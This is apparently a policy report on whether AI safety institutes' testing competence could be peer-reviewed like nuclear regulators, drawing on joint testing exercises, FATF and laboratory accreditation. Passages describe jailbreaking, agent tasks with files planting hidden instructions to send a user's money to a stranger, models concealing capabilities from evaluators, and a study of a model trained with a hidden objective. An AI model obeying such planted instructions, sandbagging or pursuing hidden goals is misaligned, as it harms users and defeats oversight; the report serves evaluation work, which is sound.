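The teams shared their code and output logs to find out why the mathematics scores differed. The causes were the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and the way the software extracted the final answer from the text. After the correction, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points. The model's apparent error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the test had caused more than half of the apparent mistakes.

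The reading scores differed because the teams had deliberately prompted the model in different ways, not because of such a mistake. Singapore gave it basic instructions and four examples, while the UK gave it only basic instructions. The US team wrote detailed instructions, had the model reason step by step, and spent extra time improving the prompts. The US score was 9.4 points higher than the UK's.

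Both figures are correct. The UK figure shows roughly what the model does with little help, and the US figure shows what a determined user can get out of it. But the difference would matter a great deal in a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A team that put little effort into its prompts could report that the model can't help, and a more patient malicious user might then find that it can.

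In this small exercise, unlike in SARCoN and IRRS missions, several groups of experts did the same work independently, and a fault in one group's method showed in its result. However, the exercise tested ordinary academic skills on benchmarks that the participants acknowledged were probably too easy for the model, and agreement on school mathematics is weak evidence that the same teams would agree about biological weapons.

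### Where human judges disagreed

Later exercises involved more judgement. In the second, nine members put harmful requests to two models in ten languages, and both people and another AI model decided whether each response was acceptable. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people judged, on average, 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Protection was weakest against jailbreaking, in which a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

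The AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the tested model had opened with a warning but then given harmful information, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked about testing its DNA. The model explained the requirements for the sample and recommended getting legal advice. The AI judge accepted this answer, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the user.

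Human judgments were not a perfect standard either. Some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few annotators to check one another's work. Differences in national law also caused disagreement. One request was meant to test whether the models would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese responses, pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The same answer was therefore unacceptable in one country and harmless in another, and more training for the annotators would not have removed the disagreement.

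The third exercise tested agents, models that can use software tools to carry out a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious requests. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file with hidden instructions, for example to send the user's money to a stranger.

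One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. These figures are a less reliable measure of safety than they seem, because an agent could fail a harmless task just by using a tool incorrectly. When tested in English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Some of the simulated tools were also unrealistic, and in a few cases the agents noticed that they were in a simulation.

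Annotators sometimes disagreed about the same sequence of actions. They had to decide, for instance, whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some marked nearly every case as a pass or a fail, while others chose "not applicable" more readily. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing beforehand on the criteria for ambiguous tasks. Two AI judges did no better. Depending on the language, one differed from the human verdict in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%.

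Teams from the UK, Australia and the European Commission's AI Office ran the hacking tasks, first with identical settings and then varying one at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), brought almost no extra successes. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, faults in the test environment were found in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the teams may have underestimated what the models could do. That summary attributes a drop in performance at more random settings to the wrong model, but the full report by Seah and colleagues attributes it correctly.

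The US center did not take part in the second or third exercise, although the third used the center's version of one of the hacking benchmarks.

### Common methods without common qualifications

AI institutes have begun to agree on how to test a model. They share open software, such as Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect. In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, which is for outside evaluators and builds on an earlier NIST document. It covers how to define the aim of an evaluation, choose a benchmark, keep results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and look for errors, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

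Members have also published views on open questions. France's institute advises evaluators with little time or money to ask first which decision a test will inform, and to start with light tests before running deeper ones. Canada's institute wants evaluators to disclose as much as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards.

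In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK government offered its AI institute's expertise to other countries and said the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting.

The joint exercises and UK AISI's account of the guidance deal with the tests and contain no competence profiles for evaluators, no required qualifications and no method for finding gaps in an institute's staff. The closest thing to a staff requirement in the exercises was that native speakers should check the translations. An institute that wants to hire someone to test models for dangerous knowledge of biology has to decide for itself how much biology, programming and statistics the person needs. A new nuclear regulator can at least start from the IAEA's 18 competence areas or the 28 posts that the Ibero-American regulators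 described.

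## Whether peer review of AI institutes' expertise is feasible

A government could already invite foreign experts to review its AI institute, just as governments invite IRRS teams. But the experts would struggle to find a standard to judge the institute against, because AI institutes have agreed on some testing methods but not on what a tester has to know.

### What the nuclear reviews depend on

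Seven conditions make the nuclear reviews possible. AI institutes meet some of them already and could meet most of the others fairly soon.

| Condition | Nuclear regulators | AI institutes | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Requirement 18 and the guides that explain it | Joint guidance on testing methods, no common rules on staff | Could build soon |
| Defined functions | Five main functions, from assessment to writing regulations | All of them test models; other duties vary | Has it for testing |
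| Experienced reviewers | Senior regulators, many of whom have been on earlier missions | A small pool of evaluators, mostly new to peer review | Could build slowly |
| Host's invitation | A government asks, or EU law obliges it to | One willing government would be enough | Could have at once |
| Protection of secrets | Host and IAEA agree on the scope beforehand | Unreleased models, hazardous biology, classified tests | Lacks it for the most sensitive work |
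| Secretariat | The IAEA | One member coordinates the network | Could build soon |
| Follow-up | A second mission after two to four years | No reviews to follow up yet | Could build soon |

The closest thing to a standard is the guidance that the institutes' international network, NAAIMES (2026), wrote for outside evaluators. Reviewers could check whether an institute follows this advice itself, for example by keeping logs that let others trace errors. They could not use it to argue that an institute needs a particular specialist, such as a virologist. The ten members have already agreed on one document, so adding a few pages on competence might take months rather than years. UK AISI says their next guidance will focus on AI agents.

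All the institutes test AI systems, but they contribute to testing in different ways. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) compares members' roles in the network's three joint exercises. Kenya's researchers, for instance, wrote tasks about several kinds of online scam, prepared the Kiswahili test data and took part in the cybersecurity analysis. The paper argues that some evaluators face a "control gap" as well as a lack of capacity, because other organizations control the design of the tests or the resources needed to run them. Reviewers would have to distinguish the two problems, because training would not help an institute whose staff are excellent but can only run tests that someone else designed, on computing credits from the company they are testing.

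Reviewers are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that only a few hundred people outside the AI companies work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced models. They belong to a handful of non-profits and government institutes, so many probably know one another.

The network also needs someone to organize reviews. *Safer together*, an article about a report by the think tank The Future Society, compares a secretariat that rotates between members, one that stays in a single country, and one inside an intergovernmental body such as the OECD or the United Nations. A rotating secretariat would lose institutional memory at each handover, and a fixed national one could look biased. An intergovernmental body would be slower and might find it harder to get companies to share their models. Although the UK can coordinate a workshop, it should not choose its own reviewers,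 so the appearance of bias is a bigger problem for peer review than for ordinary meetings.

### A competence profile for one task

Suppose a company gives an institute access to an unreleased model, and the institute has to find out whether the model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The institute may have little time to do this. Under Google's proposal for a US regulator, developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

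The institute's staff first have to decide which steps of the work to test, since a model might explain how to order materials but not how to grow a virus. They then write or choose questions, try to get the model's best answers, and judge whether those answers would make a difference. The most direct evidence comes from a human uplift trial, which compares people who use the model with people who have only ordinary sources. Official documents seldom call for one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found such trials in only two of the texts it examined, the EU's code of practice and the UK institute's 2024 description of its approach.

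The table adapts the IAEA's four quadrants to this task, using the handbook's basic, medium and high levels. It is an illustration, and no institute uses it.

| Quadrant | Competence | Level | Evidence a reviewer could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal and organizational basis | Rules on hazardous biological information; terms of access to the model | Medium | Written procedures; the access agreement, with commercial terms removed |
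| 1. Legal and organizational basis | Knowing whom to warn about a serious result | Medium | Record of a past warning and the time it took |
| 2. Technical disciplines | Microbiology, including laboratory work | High | Careers and publications; a discussion of sample questions with a biologist on the review team |
| 2. Technical disciplines | Getting a model's best performance and noticing when it hides an ability | High | Logs that show how scores changed as the team improved its prompts and tools |
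| 2. Technical disciplines | Statistics and the design of trials | High | Analysis plans dated before the results |
| 3. Evaluation practices | Choosing a test that fits the decision, and stating its limits | High | An old report with its drafts and internal comments |
| 3. Evaluation practices | Checking the developer's own safety evidence | Medium | A case in which staff reran a developer's test |
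| 4. Personal and behavioural competences | Reporting an unwelcome result under time pressure | High | Separate interviews with junior and senior staff about a past disagreement |

As in the seismic example, the levels apply to the team as a whole, not to each member. A virologist who has never prompted a model and an engineer who has never worked in a laboratory could do the job together if each understands enough to question the other.

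Statistics needs the high level because a less skilled evaluator can run a trial that is too small to detect a real effect. Imagine an uplift trial with 20 people in each group, in which six people (30%) complete the task with the model and two (10%) complete it without. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, almost a quarter of the time. An evaluator with medium competence might correctly report that the trial found no significant effect, and a minister might read this as proof that the model is harmless. An evaluator with high competence would have said before the trial began that 40 people were too few.

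The ability to notice hidden capabilities has no obvious nuclear counterpart, since a reactor does not perform differently because an inspector is watching. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that even mandatory testing would not be enough if a model could hide its capabilities from evaluators. Reviewers would also have the least evidence for judging this competence. They could confirm from logs that staff looked for concealment, but if the staff found none, reviewers could not tell whether the model had concealed nothing or the staff had missed it.

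### What has been proposed so far

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" usually apply the idea of the agency's safeguards inspections to AI companies and their computing power, and most have little to do with reviewing institutes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) gives one of the more detailed versions. It proposes an international agency that would set standards for training the largest models, compare what companies publish with what they do, and eventually audit data centres. States without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips.

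Critics object that states don't agree about the risks, that software is harder to monitor than uranium, and that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that testing will supply evidence on the risks and that training a large model requires enormous, visible facilities. He also cites assessments that judge the IAEA a success. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which favours an IAEA-like body, raises two more objections, that diplomacy moves slowly and that the industry could capture the new agency.

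People in this debate can easily confuse the IAEA's safeguards with its safety work. Belfield likens agreed methods of testing models to "IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety", although safeguards do not assess safety. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report that draws lessons from several international bodies, lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty under nuclear safety, beside the convention whose parties review one another. The confusion matters because safeguards and peer review require very different things of a government. A state that would never allow foreigners into its data centres might still answer their questions about how its testers were trained.

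A second group of proposals calls for examining governments instead of companies. Belfield reports that Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an International AI Organization should certify whole jurisdictions, much as other bodies do in aviation and shipping. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes how such bodies check whether countries have adopted good rules and sometimes whether they enforce them. An organization that certified a country's enforcement would eventually have to ask whether the enforcers were competent.

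Mutual recognition comes closer to peer review. *Safer together* suggests that when one institute has tested a model, the others could accept the result, which would spare developers from repeating the same tests in ten countries. But Japan would need reason to believe that Canada's testers were as good as its own, and a peer review could provide one. The article also recommends exchanging staff. Exchanges are cheaper, and a secondee who spends six months in another institute will probably learn more about its weaknesses than a reviewer who visits for two weeks, though the secondee has no duty to report them.

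Several governments and organizations accredit outside evaluators or propose to:

| Source | Who would be accredited | By whom |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of Dubai's financial centre, described in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* | Certification bodies | A data protection commissioner |
| ARI (2026), a US policy proposal | Private verifiers | The federal government, which keeps all binding powers |
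| Draft laws in Kenya and Nigeria, described in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* | AI auditors | A national regulator |
| AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* | Firms that test AI products in Singapore | The foundation, which belongs to a government agency |

Singapore's scheme is the most concrete of these. It was due to start by the third quarter of 2026 and is meant to create a supply of competent firms for sectors such as health care and finance, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Someone also has to check the accreditor. This matters most for ARI's proposal, because a government that backstops private verifiers has to be able to tell when they are wrong, which the IAEA would call being an "intelligent customer".

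Much of this is still only proposed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a regulatory proposal by OpenAI and found that most of the measurement methods and assessor institutions the proposal depended on did not exist yet.

Reviewers can also rate a country's testing capacity without visiting it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses public records to sort countries into tiers. To reach the top tier for benchmarks and datasets, a country has to maintain them and have users abroad, among other conditions. A desk study like this is cheap, needs no permission and can be repeated every year. But because it relies on public records, it would give a low score to even a very good institute that tests models in secret for its government, and it would give credit for a flawed test that was published.

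At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the framework would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support to help every country implement the measures. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

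Guterres was mainly talking about oversight of models and the companies that make them. Still, a framework that asked every country to rely on comparable evaluations would make the evaluators' competence an international concern. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) offers one possible starting point. It proposed in January that the UN's talks on AI produce a common framework for evaluating advanced models.

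### Reviews of financial rules and of laboratories

Countries or their agencies have long assessed one another under two systems outside nuclear safety. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 established in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its mutual evaluations resemble IRRS missions in many ways. The country first submits documents, then a team mainly from other governments spends about two weeks there and drafts a report.

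FATF reviews differ in their grading and consequences. Assessors grade a country's laws against 40 recommendations, and separately grade how well the system works in practice against 11 outcomes. The full membership debates the report before adopting it, and the FATF publishes it. The FATF may put countries with serious weaknesses on a public grey list for closer monitoring or, in the worst cases, on a blacklist. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends the FATF as a model for AI standards because of these consequences, though its proposal is for AI companies rather than institutes.

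Grey-listing puts financial pressure on countries. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that it reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily written its recommendations into their laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. Most countries did much worse at making those rules work, which can take longer than passing them. A parliament can ban anonymous companies in one session, but the country may need years to train investigators who can trace the money.

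An AI institute could likewise publish a good testing manual long before it had good testers, so a review should judge the two separately. The blacklist would be harder to copy. Banks avoid listed countries because dealing with them is risky and costly, but nobody loses money if an AI institute lacks a statistician. The threat of a penalty would also make hosts less candid, and most of a voluntary review's value comes from their candour.

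Laboratory accreditation is less well known but probably more relevant, because AI institutes also carry out measurements. A laboratory that tests drinking water for lead can ask a national accreditation body to confirm that it works competently, usually against the standard ISO/IEC 17025. The accreditation body must meet another standard, ISO/IEC 17011. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *SAC-SINGLAS 001* (2026) describes a national scheme that follows both standards and the requirements of international recognition arrangements.

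Under those arrangements, accreditation bodies evaluate one another. A team from several countries reads one body's files, interviews its staff and watches its assessors during a laboratory visit, much as IRRS reviewers watch inspectors. If the body passes, its counterparts abroad accept the results of the laboratories it has accredited and re-evaluate the body at least every four years.

The clearest effect is this acceptance, which lets an exporter have a product tested once at home instead of again in each country that buys it. It shows that the authorities trust the system, but not that the laboratories have become more accurate. Laboratories rely on proficiency testing to check accuracy. An organizer sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. If the organizer knows how much lead is in a water sample, it can tell which laboratories were right without a committee's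 judgment.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that the existing accreditation networks should extend their work to AI. These networks already have trained evaluators, complaints procedures and a secretariat, which would save the AI institutes much time. They have less experience with subjects in which experts disagree about the right method. For example, nobody has a way to measure whether a chatbot would help a terrorist that is as settled as the chemistry of lead in water.

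### Objections to reviewing AI institutes

The three-year cycle suggested for SARCoN looks far too long for AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* notes that international rules take years to negotiate, while AI systems change every month or even every week. A reviewer who found an institute skilled at prompting in 2023 would have learned almost nothing about its ability to test AI agents in 2026.

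But some parts of the profile go out of date faster than others. The need for virology, statistics and the courage to report bad news changes slowly, while knowledge of how to get the best out of a particular kind of model may be obsolete within a year. The AI Verify Foundation accredits firms for only 12 months, partly so that they have to show they are still competent. An institute could likewise recheck the fastest-changing skills every year and have foreign reviewers examine the rest every few years.

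Annual visits would take too much of senior evaluators' time. Suppose that 300 people in the world do this work, and that 30 of them are senior enough to judge a colleague and have the time to travel. Reviewing all ten members of the network every year, with four reviewers each, would require filling 40 reviewer places, so the average senior evaluator would make more than one trip a year. Visiting each member every three years would reduce that to about 13 places a year.

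The companies employ many more experts, but they can't judge the bodies that test their products. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes even independent evaluation as dependent on the goodwill of a few developers, who decide what evaluators see and how long they have. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories with access similar to employees'. This may improve the tests, but an evaluator who works inside a company for a year will find it harder to act as an outsider when reviewing an institute that has just criticized that company.

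A review team therefore needs people from elsewhere. Most rows of the profile do not require experience at an AI company. A biologist from a public health laboratory could judge the biology questions, a medical statistician could judge the trial, and someone who has served on IRRS missions would know how to interview nervous staff. Only the row on getting a model's best performance clearly needs an AI specialist, and one or two per team might be enough. Company staff could answer the team's questions, as operators do in nuclear reviews, without helping to write the findings.

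The remaining problem is that members of a small group would review one another and may be lenient in the hope of getting lenient reviews in return. The nuclear reviews have never fully overcome this problem. Including outsiders on the team reduces it, as would a rule that nobody reviews an institute where they have worked or are applying for a job.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Developers give an institute access to unreleased models on the understanding that it will not show them to foreigners, and a good set of questions about pathogens is itself hazardous. But a reviewer can learn a lot about an institute's competence without seeing either. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute advises evaluators to state why they developed a test, which risks it addresses and in which contexts the results apply. A reviewer could work from such records for a model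 that has already been released, with the most dangerous questions blacked out. Biologists with security clearance could look at a small sample of those questions at the institute.

This does not help with work that is entirely classified. The United States has had a classified process for benchmarking models since June 2026, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Foreign reviewers would probably see only unclassified work, and a favourable report on it could mislead readers about the rest. The report would have to state what the team was not allowed to examine, as a limited-scope IRRS report does.

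Rival states are the least likely to open their institutes to foreign reviewers. China hosted an IRRS team in 2025, but a nuclear safety regulator is easier to show foreigners than an office that studies cyberattacks and biological weapons. Cooperation has weakened even among allies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the US withdrawal from joint testing has made the network's coordination "increasingly nominal". That seems too harsh, since the other members finished two more exercises and a guidance document. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* discusses tiers of membership and whether to include China. Tiers might let a country take part in common tests without hosting reviewers.

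Peer review of AI institutes can be useful even if some countries don't take part. The IAEA's missions began with three hosts, and each could use its report whether or not other countries joined. Without China and the United States, peer review would lose the benefit of reassuring rivals about each other, but a review of staffing was unlikely to do that anyway.

### Testing the testers directly

Reviewers could give several AI institutes the same model with known flaws and see what each one finds, rather than asking whether their staff seem competent. This kind of proficiency testing would avoid the reliance on self-assessment that weakens both SARCoN and IRRS missions.

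In an Anthropic experiment described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which did not, could use the model only through its ordinary interface, without access to its internal workings or training data. The results therefore depended on access as well as skill, so reviewers comparing institutes would have to give them all the same access.

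For a test in biology, the organizers could take a model that anyone can download and train it on detailed facts about an invented microbe. They could then train it to refuse questions about the microbe unless the user phrases them in a certain way. An institute that found that phrasing would have shown the skill that matters, and a leak would endanger nobody.

Scoring takes some care. Suppose that the organizers plant ten flaws and get these invented results:

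| | Problems reported | Planted flaws found | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute A | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Institute B | 25 | 8 | 17 |

Institute B missed fewer flaws, but a minister who received its report would have to sort through 25 warnings. Some of the other 17 warnings may be false alarms and others may be real flaws the organizers did not know about, so someone has to check each one before marking it wrong.

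The difference between six and eight is also very weak evidence that one institute is better. If two equally good institutes each had a 60% chance of finding any given flaw, independently of the others, their scores would differ by two or more about half the time. Ten flaws are enough to identify an institute that finds only one or two, but far too few to rank institutes. More flaws would give a more precise score but take more work to plant and look for.

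Even a precise test score would leave out much of what a review covers. An institute might score well because of one skilled contractor who leaves the next month. The test would not show whether the institute could handle two models at once, whether a director who used to work at OpenAI is too lenient with the company, or whether anyone in government reads the results. Institutes could also assign their best people to the test and leave everyday work to others, as laboratories are sometimes tempted to do with samples they recognize as tests.

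A direct test and a visit are therefore more useful together than either is alone. If the institute misses a flaw in the test, reviewers can ask why during the visit. Nobody may have had the skill to find it, which calls for training or recruitment. Or a junior engineer may have found it and the manager left it out of the report, which calls for a different manager.

### The smallest workable pilot

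One institute could host a pilot review without a treaty, a new organization or a rival's consent. The design suggested below is based on the IAEA's reviews of nuclear regulators.

| Element | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Host | UK AISI |
| Reviewers | Two separate teams of three: an evaluator from another institute, a biologist, and an experienced peer reviewer from nuclear safety or laboratory accreditation |
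| Organizer | Another member of the network, such as Canada |
| Scope | Competence to test models for dangerous biological knowledge |
| Standard | The network's 2026 guidance, plus a competence profile of two or three pages |
| Direct test | One altered open model, which the host and two other institutes examine for a week |
| Duration | Five months, including five days on site, and a follow-up a year later |
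| Output | A public report of about ten pages, with a confidential annex |

The UK institute is a natural first host because it has a large technical staff and has published an approach that includes uplift trials. A smaller institute might learn more from a review, but if the result was unhelpful, it could be hard to tell whether the method was at fault or there was nothing to examine. Since the UK coordinates the network, another member would have to choose the reviewers.

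Writing the profile and preparing the altered model would take the first two months. In the third month, the host would rate its own staff against the profile, and the three institutes would take the direct test. The visit would follow in the fourth month and the report in the fifth. If each of the six reviewers spent three days reading and five on site, the pilot would take 48 person-days of their time. The Lithuanian mission took 120 person-days on site alone, though its scope was much broader.

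The reviewers would write their findings in the IRRS format. Before the visit, the host would agree to publish the report and to accept the follow-up on a fixed date, so that it could not postpone either if the result was embarrassing. Test questions, details of company models and remarks about individual employees would go in the annex.

Using two teams would add to the cost of the pilot, but it would show whether separate teams reach the same findings, which the nuclear reviews have never shown. The teams would read the same documents, interview the same people at different times and submit their findings before comparing them. If they agreed on most of the serious problems, the network could extend the reviews to other members with one team each. If they did not, it should rewrite the profile before anyone relied on a report.

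The direct test would also check the reviewers' judgement, as long as they submitted their first assessment of the host's technical competence before seeing the score. They could then use the last day of the visit to ask about the flaws the host had missed. If both teams had praised the staff but the host had found only one flaw in ten, the network would know that its reviewers could be as easily impressed as those who visited Japan in 2007.
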